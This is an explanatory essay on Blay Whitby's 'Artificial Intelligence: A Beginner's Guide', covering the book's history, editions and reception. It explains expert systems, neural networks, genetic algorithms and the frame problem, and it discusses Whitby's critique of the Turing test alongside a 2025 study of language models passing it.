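# Blay Whitby's "Artificial Intelligence: A Beginner's Guide" and its account of AI for the general reader

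## What the book is, who wrote it and for whom

*Artificial Intelligence: A Beginner's Guide* is a short introduction to artificial intelligence (AI) by Blay Whitby, a philosopher and technology ethicist at the University of Sussex in England. Oneworld Publications published it in paperback in July 2003, and it has since appeared as an e-book and an audiobook. AI is the study and building of machines that do things that seem to need intelligence. *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, the opening section of a current online textbook, describes the field's scientific goal as understanding what makes intelligent behaviour possible in both natural and artificial systems.

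Whitby's guide seems to focus more on ideas than on engineering. A reader of the 2003 printing, writing on the Hanworks blog in *Artificial Intelligence* (2007), found little about technique but "a healthy dose of discussion on the philosophy regarding AI". Oneworld has marketed the book to people with no technical expertise, but it may also suit some students. On Goodreads, a Thai reviewer who had tutored undergraduates in AI wished that they could read Whitby before their course textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which in the reviewer's view covers philosophy only briefly, in its first chapter. Whitby also recommends reading Russell and Norvig next, in the further reading for the guide's preface, according to Matt Rumble's blog post *Artificial Intelligence* (2012).

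Rumble's post matters because little of the book's text is publicly available. The University of Sussex's repository has a record of the guide but no file. Rumble, who had borrowed the book from Bristol Central Library for a student project, copied out six passages from page 4 and pages 25 to 28, all about computer chess and game-playing. The post also reproduces the further reading for the preface and every chapter, apparently with Whitby's own remarks (one entry includes "My favourite is"). The only other public evidence of the book's contents is its chapter titles, the publisher's descriptions and readers' comments.

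### Whitby and the earlier books

Whitby took a degree at New College, Oxford, in 1974. Richard Ennals, who reviewed Whitby's first book in 1989, traced its outlook to Whitby's time in the Royal Air Force and in industry, study of philosophy, and research at Brighton Polytechnic. By the time of the guide, Whitby was a lecturer on cognitive science and AI at Sussex. The author's note on Simon & Schuster's *Blay Whitby* page lists nearly two decades of teaching AI, the editorship of the British journal AISB, and regular appearances as a commentator on CNN and elsewhere. Whitby received a doctorate from Middlesex University at about the same time as the guide appeared, in 2003 by most accounts but in 2004 according to PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, with a thesis titled *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*.

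Whitby had been concerned with the social side of AI from the start. According to Bookwire's description, *Artificial Intelligence: A Handbook of Professionalism* (1988) dealt with military funding, the law, AI in the workplace and a code of conduct for AI professionals. Ennals, who reviewed the handbook, related it to a mid-1980s dispute over the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned missile shield. AI researchers in Britain had to decide whether to accept money for a project that critics widely thought could not work. Ennals had written a partisan book against taking part, and found Whitby's "more detached, tentative and philosophical". Ennals praised the range of questions Whitby raised, but thought that, as a handbook, it should have followed some hard cases through, such as that of an AI specialist who discovers financial malpractice at a defence contractor.

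Whitby published *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence* eight years later, in 1996. According to the summary in the Sussex repository, he argued that earlier technologies were noisy and spectacular, while computing works silently, under the bonnet of a car or inside a washing machine, so people neglect its less tangible effects. He held that the discussion has to reach beyond specialists because almost everyone makes decisions that shape how technology affects us. That was already a reason to write a beginner's guide, and the guide's last chapter refers readers to *Reflections* for the social questions.

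The later publications on the University of Sussex's *Blay Whitby* page continue this theme, with papers on robot nannies, the abuse of robots, robot lovers and machines as moral advisers. In a research statement at Sussex, Whitby wants people in AI "to take a more professional and responsible attitude", a phrase that would fit in the 1988 handbook. Whitby has also taken the subject into public life. *Biography*, a page on Whitby's own site, mentions the advisory board of the British parliament's all-party group on AI, the ethics committee of BCS, the professional body for computing, and regular talks in community settings. Whitby teaches the technical material but does research in ethics, which may help explain why the guide's philosophy can seem fuller than its engineering.

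### AI in 2003 and since

Someone who picked up the guide in 2003 had most likely met AI as a game or a toy. Chess computers that played very well were for sale "in almost every mall or high street", Whitby wrote in one of the passages that Rumble copied. A toy robot dog appeared on the cover of at least one printing. The Thai reviewer on Goodreads had owned a similar one from Wal-Mart, which wiggled its ears, shook its head and flashed its lights. More serious uses were out of public view. John Orman, another Goodreads reviewer, cited the book's example of NASA software that scheduled the 10,000 engineering operations needed to ready a space shuttle and saved almost a year of human work per launch. The publisher of a rival 2003 book, *Introducing Artificial Intelligence*, described the field similarly, saying that machines could beat the best human chess players and humanoid robots could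 walk, but that progress had been "slow and difficult". Each of these systems did only one kind of task.

Afterwards, the main change was in how people make the programs. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) describes a shift between 2005 and 2018 from developing AI programs by hand to training them on examples, with near-human results in tasks such as classifying images and recognising speech. Much of the later progress came from neural networks, programs of many simple connected units that learn by adjusting the strengths of the connections. Neural networks already existed when Whitby wrote, and Rumble considers his treatment of them more thorough than the rest of the book. The same shift led to large language models, which are neural networks that have learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They are the basis of current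 chatbots and of agents, which carry out tasks of many steps. A single model can draft a letter, explain a chess opening and write a computer program, all from requests in ordinary language. People reading Whitby's book today have probably talked to a machine already, while readers in 2003 would mostly have known about that from films.

### Editions and chapters

The guide could have taken account of these changes only if Whitby revised it, and the book trade's records conflict on whether he did. The German bookseller Schweitzer dates the first paperback to 3 July 2003 and lists a second, published on 1 August 2008 with a new ISBN, as a "Revised edition". Simon & Schuster distributes the e-book of 1 December 2012, which it calls the "2nd Edition, Revised".

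The other evidence suggests that the text changed little. Bookshare, a library of accessible e-books, also lists a "2nd Edition", but with a copyright date of 2003. Bolinda Publishing's 2012 audiobook has a rights line, reproduced by Audible, that reads "©2003" and refers to the first edition, although the supposedly revised paperback had been on sale for four years by then. The reading lists are stronger evidence. Rumble's library copy was printed, since the post appeared five months before the e-book. Rumble does not say which printing, but nothing in its lists is later than 2003, and they describe a 2002 work by the roboticist Rodney Brooks as his "latest book". Whitby would surely have updated that if he had seriously reworked the text for 2008. "Revised" probably means a new cover and typesetting, perhaps with small corrections, and the substance of the book is best dated to 2003.

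Page counts do not help settle the matter, because the sources disagree. Open Library gives 144 pages for the 2003 printing and Goodreads gives 224, while Schweitzer lists the 2008 paperback as shorter than the original and Sussex lists it as longer. Goodreads also gives 1988 as the year of first publication. The mistake can be traced to a second Goodreads entry, which combines the beginner's guide's description and reviews with the title, date and 194 pages of the *Handbook of Professionalism*. A Texas A&M University library record confirms that the 194 pages belong to the handbook, a different book from a different publisher.

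The e-book has a preface, six chapters and a bibliography. The chapter titles below come from Perlego, an online subscription library. Next to each title are the subjects of its further reading, which Rumble copied from the printed book under the same six headings. These subjects give a fair idea of what each chapter is about.

| Chapter | Subjects of its further reading |
|---|---|
| 1. What is AI? | Early American research, Alan Turing and wartime codebreaking, a contest for conversation programs, the flight of birds and aircraft |
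| 2. AI at work | NASA's projects, search, programs that apply specialists' knowledge, chess, data mining |
| 3. AI and biology | Neural networks, evolution, designs borrowed from living things |
| 4. Some challenges | How a program can know what an action leaves unchanged, philosophers' objections to machine minds, artificial life, robots |
| 5. AI diffuses | The evolution of the human mind, consciousness, cognitive science |
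| 6. Present and future trends | Social implications, the prospect of robots taking over, creativity and art |

Two booksellers, Lehmanns and World of Books, give a different list of five chapters for the 2003 printing: "What is AI?", "AI in Industry", "Robots and Artificial Life", "AI and Psychology" and "AI and Philosophy". These titles are most likely an early plan that Whitby then changed. Both shops show the same list beside the same author's note, so they probably copied it from the same trade data, which publishers commonly send out before a book is finished. The Hanworks blogger, who can only have read the 2003 printing, also reported a discussion of what AI holds for the future. That matches the sixth chapter of the longer list but doesn't obviously belong in any of the five. Only a copy of the first printing would confirm this, and if it did have the five chapters, the 2008 paperback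 was a real reorganisation.

### Reception

Simon & Schuster promotes the book on its website with praise from people in the field. Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield, calls it "clear and level-headed" and likes that it "makes it clear what AI is not". Margaret Boden, well known for her own books on AI and creativity, found it "exciting, informative and up-to-date". The philosopher Andy Clark found it "mercifully code-free" and balanced. Steve Grand, the author of *Creation: Life and How to Make It*, called it "infectiously enthusiastic".

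These are endorsements, which a publisher selects, and several of the endorsers had some connection with Whitby. Boden was a research professor at Sussex, Whitby's university, and the founding dean of a school there. Clark had edited *Machines and Thought* (1996) with Peter Millican, a collection on Turing's legacy that includes a chapter by Whitby. The guide's reading lists, as Rumble reproduces them, also recommend two books by Boden, two by Clark and one by Grand. These connections don't make the praise insincere, since experts in a small field tend to know and read one another, but the endorsements cannot replace a review by someone with no stake in the book.

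No newspaper or journal seems to have printed an independent review of the guide. The 1988 handbook had received a review from Ennals and another from Cambridge University Press in 1989. Independent opinion of the guide comes from ordinary readers, 116 of whom have rated it on Goodreads, for an average of about 3.4 stars out of five. Three stars is the most common score, and 53 readers gave four or five. The written comments are more favourable than the ratings. In 2017 one reader wrote that the book "reads like a map of the meanings of and approaches to AI", and noticed both Whitby's enthusiasm for the field and a disappointment with its academic infighting. Several others praised the plain language.

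Rumble complained that, except for neural networks, the book doesn't explain in detail how the systems work. He also noted that there is "not a single piece of code in the book", which Clark liked. In 2016, a Goodreads reviewer found the author's presence "a little overbearing" and wondered whether readers wanted Whitby's opinions. The harshest review came from an Audible listener who asked for "some real content" and could not say afterwards what the book had taught.

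The most common criticism of the book is its age. None of the six Goodreads reviewers who wrote before 2016 called the guide dated, but at least five of the fourteen since then have remarked on its age. The first, Thomas Cooper, wrote in March 2016 that AI had already achieved some of what the book treats as out of reach, and he suggested an update. By 2022 another reader thought it "really outdated". Twenty reviews are too few to establish a trend, but the timing fits the National Academies' account of when trained programs overtook hand-built ones. Most of those who complained still recommended the book to beginners. In January 2020 one reader thought it good on problems and approaches that were by then historical, adding that historical did not necessarily mean outdated.

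## How the book explains AI's methods and their limits

Some of the approaches that this last reader called historical are still in use. In a Goodreads review, John Orman listed expert systems, neural networks and genetic algorithms among the guide's subjects, and the publisher's descriptions add insect-like robots. Readers have written much less about how Whitby explains these methods. Given Rumble's complaint about the lack of detail, most people probably learned the idea behind each method but, except for neural networks, few of the steps, though these are easy enough to follow without code.

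### Rules, networks and evolution

An expert system is a program that draws conclusions by applying if-then rules taken from human specialists. A program for diagnosing cars might have one rule that if the engine won't turn over and the headlights are dim, the battery is flat, and another that if a flat battery is more than five years old, it needs replacing. The user types in the symptoms. The program finds a rule whose conditions are all met, adds its conclusion to the known facts and goes through the rules again, so the conclusion that the battery is flat can trigger the rule about replacing it. The program can also list the rules it applied, which helps anyone who has to defend the result.

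Expert systems are limited because somebody has to get every rule from a specialist and write it down. If no rule covers a case, the program has no basis for an answer. *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of a current introductory textbook on Ian Finlayson's website, explains why expert systems are "no longer widely used" and describes large language models as the most common AI systems today.

A neural network needs examples instead of rules. A single unit meant to signal coming rain might have one connection for dark clouds, with a strength, or weight, of 0.2, and one for wind, with a weight of 0.4. The unit adds up the weights of whatever is present and signals rain if the total is above 0.5. On a cloudy, still day the total is only 0.2, so the unit gives no signal, and then it rains. Training corrects this mistake by raising the weight for clouds, say by 0.2. After a second such day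 that weight is 0.6, so clouds alone now produce the signal, while wind alone, at 0.4, still does not.

Larger networks have many layers of units. For every connection, the procedure works out whether a slightly higher or lower weight would have reduced the error, then adjusts all the weights a little. A neural network learns through this repeated adjustment of numbers, whereas the publisher's description of *Artificial Intelligence* compares "computers that can learn by teaching themselves" to the film *Terminator*. Large language models learn in the same way, with billions of weights. They can handle cases that nobody wrote a rule for, the great weakness of expert systems. But they sometimes state falsehoods confidently, and a person can't simply read the reason for an answer in their weights, as they could in a list of rules.

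A genetic algorithm is a search method that keeps, combines and randomly alters the best candidate solutions over many generations. Suppose a hiker can carry 8 kg and has four items to choose from:

| Item | Weight | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | 5 kg | 6 |
| Stove | 3 kg | 5 |
| Book | 2 kg | 3 |
| Rope | 4 kg | 4 |

A string of four digits can stand for a choice of items, with 1 for "take it" and 0 for "leave it". The string 1000 (tent only) scores 6 and 0110 (stove and book) scores 8. Joining the first half of 1000 to the second half of 0110 gives 1010 (tent and book), which scores 9, more than either parent. The algorithm then drops the weakest string, 1000, and combines the other two. Taking the first digit from 1010 and the rest from 0110 gives 1110, which is too heavy at 10 kg. But if a random change flips the third digit, the result is 1100 (tent and stove), which weighs exactly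 8 kg and scores 11, the best possible.

With four items, checking all 16 choices would be quicker than running a genetic algorithm. But 50 items give more than a thousand trillion choices, and a genetic algorithm can often find a good one after checking a tiny fraction of them, although it cannot guarantee the best. The method has outlasted the expert system, and AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, applies a similar process to computer programs, with language models proposing the changes.

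### The frame problem

Orman also wrote that the biggest problem facing modern AI is the frame problem, and described this as "figuring out what has changed in an image full of millions of pixels". That is a problem in computer vision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* defines it as the problem of how to write logical formulae for the effects of actions without also writing a large number of formulae for what those actions obviously leave unchanged. The further reading for Whitby's fourth chapter is about this logical problem, so the confusion is probably Orman's rather than Whitby's.

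John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969. They wanted to prove in logic that a person who looks up a number in the telephone book can then ring it, and found they had to add a premise that the person would still have a telephone after looking it up.

The encyclopedia's example is a red object in a house. One formula states that painting an object gives it the new colour, and another states that moving an object gives it the new position. Someone paints the object blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that a blue object is now in the garden, but from these two formulae a program can prove only that the object is in the garden, because nothing rules out that moving it changed its colour. The obvious remedy is to add two "frame axioms", one stating that moving an object doesn't change its colour and the other that painting it doesn't change its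 position.

This remedy quickly becomes unwieldy. With M actions and N properties, a programmer needs almost M × N frame axioms, because most actions leave most properties unchanged. For example, 20 actions and 100 properties make 2,000 pairs. If each action changes two properties, 40 pairs involve a change, and the other 1,960 each need an axiom stating that the property stays the same. Adding one more such action would require another 98 axioms.

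Researchers therefore looked for a way to state a single general rule, that an action changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does. Classical logic cannot express this rule because adding a fact never removes a conclusion in classical logic. Under the rule, a new fact sometimes must remove one, for instance when someone moves the object into a pot of paint. Logicians developed systems that let a program withdraw conclusions, but these had problems too. In a well-known example from 1987, the Yale shooting problem, somebody loads a gun, waits and fires it at a victim. One of these systems couldn't rule out that the gun had unloaded itself during the wait and the victim survived, since that outcome broke the general rule no more often than the expected one. Later systems avoided this, and the encyclopedia now describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved", citing a 1997 book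 by Murray Shanahan.

That was six years before the guide came out. If Whitby did call the frame problem the biggest in AI, the claim is defensible only for a wider version of the problem that philosophers had taken up. Suppose a robot with a large store of facts takes a cup from a cupboard. It has to update the cup's position, but not the room's temperature or the teapot's position. If there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too. Checking every fact after every movement would take far too long. Most programs of this kind update only what obviously changed and leave the rest. Drew McDermott called this the "sleeping dog" strategy, and a robot that uses it may lose track of the spoon.

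A robot can't simply be told to consider only relevant facts, because what is relevant depends on the task. It matters that the cup is now ready to fill if the robot is making tea, and that the shelf is now clear if it is cleaning the cupboard. A programmer could list what matters in each situation, but recognising the situation already requires knowing which features are relevant. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that this regress would never end. McDermott replied that people also overlook consequences, as any novice chess player does, so a robot doesn't need to be perfect. Jerry Fodor answered that this still leaves open when the robot should stop considering consequences.

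Fodor's answer is strong against anyone who hopes to write down the rules of relevance, but weaker against a program that learns from examples. Current language models can usually tell a user that a spoon in a cup moves when the cup does, although nobody has given them an axiom about spoons, and this ability is a large part of what once looked out of reach. According to the encyclopedia, some philosophers argue that the problem also arises for neural networks. In practice, nothing guarantees that a learned sense of relevance will be right. An agent in the middle of a long task may look for a file under its old name after renaming it. A logic program with the right axioms would not make that mistake, but only within the small world its axioms cover.

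### Insect-like robots and the 007 principle

Another way to deal with the frame problem is to give a robot fewer facts to keep up to date. According to Orman, the book describes a "007 principle" in AI, by which programs are given only the information they need. The philosopher Andy Clark named the principle after James Bond, whose superiors tell agents only what a mission requires. Writing about evolution, Clark argued that animals generally don't put great effort into storing or processing information when they can use their surroundings instead. For example, a person can open the fridge to see whether there is any milk left instead of keeping a running total. *The offloaded brain*, a podcast episode that draws on Clark's 1997 book *Being There*, describes people as having "a bag of bodily tricks that minimize our need to think".

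The principle favours simple robots over machines with a full model of the world. A robot with a full model might photograph a room, build a map, find its own position and plan each step before moving. If someone shifts a chair, the map is wrong and the robot has to redo much of this work. An insect-like robot has a few direct links between sensing and moving. A leg that has swung forward pushes back, a leg that hits something on the way lifts higher and tries again, and the robot turns when a feeler touches an obstacle. Moving the chair doesn't affect this robot, because it never recorded where the chair was. Rodney Brooks, whose work Whitby recommends, built six-legged robots of this kind.

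Whitby does not seem to have presented this as easy. One Goodreads reader in 2015 took from the book that even modelling an insect's intelligence is complex. Dreyfus, who had some sympathy for the approach, complained that the robots "finesse rather than solve the frame problem", since they respond to fixed features of their surroundings and not to what those features mean in a particular situation. For example, a robot that turns away from every obstacle will turn away from a closed door that it ought to open. The 007 principle allows for this, because a machine that has to make tea needs to know much more than one that only has to walk.

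Robot vacuum cleaners show how the balance has changed. The first Roomba, launched in 2002 by a company Brooks co-founded, cleaned floors without a map by following walls and bouncing off furniture. Many current models make a map, since sensors and computing have become cheap and a map saves them from cleaning the same spot repeatedly. Language models are even further from the 007 principle, because their developers train them on an enormous range of text before anyone knows what a particular user will ask for.

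### Two programs for NASA

Orman reported two of the book's practical examples in some detail, and readers can check them against NASA's own papers. The first is the shuttle scheduling software, which NASA's Ames Research Center and Lockheed built for the Kennedy Space Center. In *The Ames-Lockheed Orbiter Processing Scheduling System*, Zweben and Gargan describe a job with thousands of tasks. Planners had been doing it by adapting the schedule of an earlier flight and holding daily meetings. Ordinary project-management software could record that one task must follow another, but not that certain work on the heat-resistant tiles required the shuttle's bay doors to be closed.

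The new program started from a complete but faulty schedule and repaired it. It first removed timing conflicts. Then it looked for other broken constraints, such as two jobs that needed the same equipment, tried a change, and counted the violations again. It kept changes that reduced the number of violations. It also occasionally kept one that increased the number, to avoid getting stuck with a schedule that no single change could improve.

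This supports Orman's description of "constraint-based reasoning". The figures of 10,000 operations and almost a year of human work saved per launch are harder to confirm. The first is at least consistent with Zweben and Gargan's "thousands of tasks". NASA Spinoff (2002) puts the savings at about $4 million a year. The shuttle flew about seven times a year in the mid-1990s, and seven years of one person's work would have cost much less than that, so the two savings figures must measure different things if both are right. The program was certainly in real use. Barretta, Johnson and colleagues explained in *Enhanced Software for Scheduling Space-Shuttle Processing* (January 2004) that the prototype had proved valuable in its first five years, but it was poorly documented and hard to maintain, and engineers had to rework it.

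The second example is wrong, at least as Orman tells it. The review describes Voyager 1 as running a scheduling program called DEVISER, but DEVISER was a planning tool for people on Earth. Vere (1985), in *Temporal Scope of Assertions and Window Cutoff*, described it as "applied experimentally" to planning for the Uranus encounter, which was part of Voyager 2's mission, not Voyager 1's. Eggemeyer and Cruz, in *PLAN-IT-2*, likewise call it a demonstration, which produced sequences of activities at an intermediate level of detail. Either Whitby or Orman introduced these errors.

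DEVISER worked backwards from its goals. If the goal was a photograph at a certain moment, the program looked for an activity that would produce one, then for whatever had to happen first, such as turning the camera, and continued until it had a timed plan. It dealt with the frame problem in a practical way, by treating a fact as true until a later one contradicted it. Vere found that using these limits on how long facts last, along with a faster way to check the order of activities, made the program about 10,000 times faster on a problem with 70 goals. But Eggemeyer and Cruz wrote that its running time grew exponentially as activities were added, and it proved a poor fit for scheduling Spacelab, a laboratory that flew in the shuttle.

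What Orman described now exists on another spacecraft, the Perseverance rover. Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, reports on two years of operating a planner that runs partly on the rover and partly on the ground. The planner lets the rover adjust to conditions its controllers did not expect, such as temperature changes.

### The rival schools

Supporters of these methods often disagreed. Some researchers wanted careful theories in formal logic, while others were happy with any trick that worked. Builders of expert systems and other programs that reason with symbols argued with those who studied neural networks, and logicians argued with those who tried to evolve artificial creatures. A Goodreads reader wrote in 2017 that Whitby was disappointed by this infighting and regretted the "lack of integration" in the field. Whitby still seems to have treated the schools fairly. Another reader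 found the book "balanced and temperate" and liked that it gave the benefits and disadvantages of each style of research.

More integration made sense because the methods have different weaknesses. Expert systems can show their reasoning but cannot learn from examples, while neural networks can learn from examples but roughly speaking cannot show their reasoning. Practising engineers had already started mixing methods. The shuttle scheduler combined constraints with if-then rules to guide its search, and it occasionally accepted a worse schedule, a technique modelled on the slow cooling of metals.

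Since then, neural networks have become the main approach to building AI, but the older methods still have uses. A language model can get an exact answer to a long calculation by writing and running a short conventional program. This is a kind of integration, though it came about because it was useful, not because the rival schools resolved their disagreement.

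## Whether machine intelligence should imitate people

Some AI researchers wanted to build a machine that could pass for a person. Others wanted useful machines and didn't mind how unlike people they were. Whitby sided with the second group. In 2015 a Goodreads reader took from the guide that we should not try to recreate human intelligence, and that AI may be a kind of intelligence that doesn't match our preconceptions.

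### How the book defines AI

Whitby's definition of AI leaves room for machine intelligence that does not imitate people. As Chen, Chen and Lin paraphrase the guide's first page in *Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2020), citing the 2008 printing, AI is the study of intelligent behaviour in humans, animals and machines, and the attempt to engineer such behaviour into an artefact. John McCarthy's 1955 definition, which Jerry Kaplan quotes in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* on Oxford University Press's blog, describes AI as getting a machine to do things that would count as intelligent if a person did them. Whitby's definition treats people as one example of intelligence among several rather than as the standard, so an insect finding its way across a floor is worth studying for its own sake.

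The difference is easy to miss. Chen and colleagues concluded, a sentence after citing Whitby, that AI gives computers "near or human-like functions". *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019) takes a view closer to Whitby's. It quotes a rule of thumb that matching a human ability is enough to count as intelligence but is not required, and gives the example of chess programs, which consider far more moves than any person could.

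The guide also covers two famous arguments about machine minds. Orman listed "the Turing machine" and the Chinese room among its material on defining intelligence. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer, so Orman probably meant the Turing test, especially since the first chapter's further reading includes a contest for conversation programs. The Thai reviewer wrote that the book discusses whether a machine really thinks or mindlessly follows orders and produces results that look like thought. None of these readers reported Whitby's verdict on the test, but he had already given one at length elsewhere.

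### The imitation game

Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 and called it the imitation game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes a judge who exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine without knowing which is which. The machine is meant to make the judge choose wrongly, while the person tries to help the judge. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

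In *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*, Whitby (1997) argued that Turing's imitation game had done AI more harm than good. The chapter grew out of a talk at a 1990 conference on Turing. Whitby wrote that the game inspired everyone in AI until 1966, distracted researchers from more promising work until about 1973, and after that mainly distracted philosophers. By 1990 he considered it "consigned to history".

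Whitby blamed this on readers who took the game for an operational definition of intelligence, not on Turing. An operational definition defines a word by a test that someone can carry out. On that reading, a machine that fools the judge is intelligent, and its builder never has to work out what intelligence is. As evidence of the misreading, Whitby pointed to the change of name from "imitation game" to "Turing test", and wrote that Turing was always careful to call it a game.

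That last claim is wrong. Turing wrote in the 1950 paper that one critic would probably be "quite willing to accept the imitation game as a test", and he called it a test again in a BBC radio discussion in 1952. But in that discussion he declined to define thinking. He seems to have treated success in the game as evidence of thinking, much as a doctor can treat a high temperature as evidence of infection without defining infection as a high temperature. According to the encyclopedia, too, he claimed only that we have good grounds for thinking a machine intelligent if it can hold such a conversation. Whitby was therefore right that Turing offered no operational definition, though the wording doesn't prove it.

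Whitby also argued that deceiving people is poor evidence of intelligence. His example was ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. It imitated a psychotherapist by picking out key words in what people typed and answering with stock phrases. Some users were convinced it understood them, yet it was no closer to intelligence than more sophisticated programs that fooled nobody. Whitby thought such work was really research into how to produce illusions in people.

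The usual reply is that ELIZA's users were off their guard, while a judge in the imitation game knows that one of the two players is a machine and tries to identify it. Diane Proudfoot, who defended the game against critics including Whitby in *Anthropomorphism and AI* (2011), developed this point. She argued that the game guards against people's readiness to see minds in machines, since a judge who gives in to it is likely to choose wrongly. This answers the ELIZA example well, but it depends on judges being hard to fool when they are trying to spot the machine.

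Whitby also complained that the game is all or nothing, with no indication of what partial success would look like or how to achieve it. He overstates the first point, because the game can measure partial success. Turing's own prediction was a percentage, and the encyclopedia notes that the percentage, the time limit and the number of exchanges can all be adjusted. A program that wins one game in five has done better than one that wins one in ten. But Whitby is right that the game doesn't show how to improve. A programmer who learns that a program won 20 per cent of its games doesn't learn what to change, and may raise the score most by adding spelling mistakes.

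Whitby's practical objection was that research aimed at the imitation game produces intellectual statues, admired for their likeness to people, when people need intellectual tools that let them do more than they could unaided. He compared good AI to a workbench, or to a machine that works automatically and out of sight. He repeated an old quip that there is no shortage of natural intelligence, and reasoned that a new technology spreads quickly only where existing means are clearly deficient.

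### Birds and aircraft

The argument against imitation relied heavily on the history of flight. Whitby had used this comparison since a 1987 article with Masoud Yazdani, subtitled "Building Birds out of Beer Cans". The guide's first reading list also covers the flight of birds and aircraft.

Some aviation pioneers, notably Otto Lilienthal, studied birds closely, but according to Whitby, working aircraft came from a better understanding of aerodynamics. He credited the Wright brothers' success to careful experiments, a thorough review of earlier attempts, and their early recognition that a pilot has to control an aircraft as well as get it off the ground. Nobody had built a practical aircraft with flapping wings, but this hardly mattered, because people wanted to cross oceans quickly and bring spacecraft back through the atmosphere. Engineers would still be failing an imitation game for flight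 in which a machine had to pass for a bird.

Artificial flight even taught people something about birds. Whitby wrote that many biologists once believed birds could soar because the sun heated the air in their hollow bones. In 1928 a young glider pilot climbed in a column of rising warm air, as birds do, and showed that the bones had nothing to do with it.

Whitby concluded that AI needs an equivalent of aerodynamics, an account of intelligence that refers to neither humans nor machines. He could offer only the beginning of such an account, which is that an intelligent thing must be able to form clear goals.

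The history is a little more complicated than this. Wilbur Wright had watched buzzards twist their wingtips to keep their balance, and the brothers made wings that twisted in a similar way. They copied this useful principle but not the flapping. This is consistent with a moderate version of Whitby's argument, that engineers may borrow from nature as long as resemblance is not the goal.

Flight is also only one precedent. AI has so far been more like the steam engine, which pumped water out of mines for about a century before anyone had a theory of heat that explained it. Researchers have built very capable systems without the theory that Whitby thought they needed. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, describes the field as pragmatic, and more interested in producing intelligent behaviour than in defining the essence of intelligence.

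### Turing's paper as a study of attitudes

Whitby had to explain what the game was for if Turing was not defining intelligence. He starts with Turing's wartime work on the Enigma machine, which the German forces used to encode messages. Polish codebreakers had used patterns in the coded messages to work out how the machine was built. Turing was one of the few people who fully appreciated that this meant a physical machine and a logical system could be exact counterparts.

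In the first version of the imitation game, the players are a man and a woman, and the judge has to tell them apart from their typed answers. Whitby called this "Enigma revisited, but with human beings", because the judge works back from output to physical differences. A machine then takes one player's place. If the judge does no better than before, it is hard to insist that the physical difference between a person and a machine matters much to whether something can think. Whitby thought that computer scientists increasingly understood this by 1950, and that Turing devised the game to show it to philosophers and the public, who did not.

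The rest of Whitby's interpretation concerns the judge. He argued that calling something intelligent is partly a moral and social act, because people feel obliged to treat intelligent things in certain ways, and they more readily call something intelligent if they can have an interesting conversation with it. On his reading, Turing wanted readers to ask how they would react to a machine that won the game. This reading has support in a 1948 report, where Turing observed that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself.

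More support came in October 2025, at a Royal Society meeting in London marking the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper. According to Communications of the ACM's *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test*, the Cambridge professor Sarah Dillon cited Turing's student Robin Gandy, who recalled that Turing wrote the paper quickly and with relish, as propaganda for the new field. Dillon also counted seven different imitation games in the paper, which would be odd if it were meant to set one standard test.

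Still, attitudes cannot have been Turing's only concern. He answered nine objections to thinking machines, including a technical one from mathematical logic, and in his paper's opening paragraph he rejected using an opinion survey to settle whether machines can think. Whitby acknowledged that Turing rejected the survey, but thought the paper could be read as mainly about attitudes. It seems more likely that Turing wanted both to win the argument and to change how people felt about thinking machines.

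Turing also predicted that by the end of the century people could speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them. This has partly come true, since AI companies now label part of a chatbot's work "thinking" and most users don't object. But people who disagree are still easy to find. Dillon, for example, told the London meeting that language models are "just sequence prediction machines".

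### The forecast about the game

Whitby expected Turing's other prediction, about how often machines would win, to fail by 2000, and added that success in the game would "probably never be achieved". He was right about 2000. The encyclopedia reports that fairly unsubtle questions easily caught every entrant in the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for conversation programs. In 2014 newspapers announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed by fooling 33 per cent of the judges, but the trial was very small, and another program had fooled half of its judges in 1991.

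Much stronger evidence came from Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). They recruited students and paid online participants and ran about a thousand games. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. In some games the researchers told the program to play a shy young person who used slang and knew internet culture. If judges could not tell the program from the person, they would pick the program about half the time.

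| Program | Games in which the judge took it for the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing the character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, playing the character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, without the character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without the character | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without the character | 21% |

GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, seemed more human to the judges than the humans did. Even without the character, it won more than the three games in ten that Turing predicted, so Whitby's forecast was wrong by Turing's numbers. Turing specified an average judge and five minutes of questions. Someone could still defend the forecast by asking for expert judges and several hours, since Whitby did write in one place of passing the test "in its entirety".

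The forecast failed mainly because Whitby doubted that success in the imitation game could simply emerge in computers with enough memory and speed. That is close to what happened. GPT-4.5 gained the ability to win through the training of a very large network on a great deal of text, although OpenAI did not build it for that purpose. The researchers needed only a written instruction to bring the ability out.

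The lowest scores in the table, however, support Whitby. ELIZA, a 1960s program that matched key words, did about as well as GPT-4o, which could write working software and explain a legal contract. A test that scores the two about equally is not measuring intelligence. The gap between GPT-4.5's two scores supports him just as strongly, because the model was the same in both cases and only its manner had changed.

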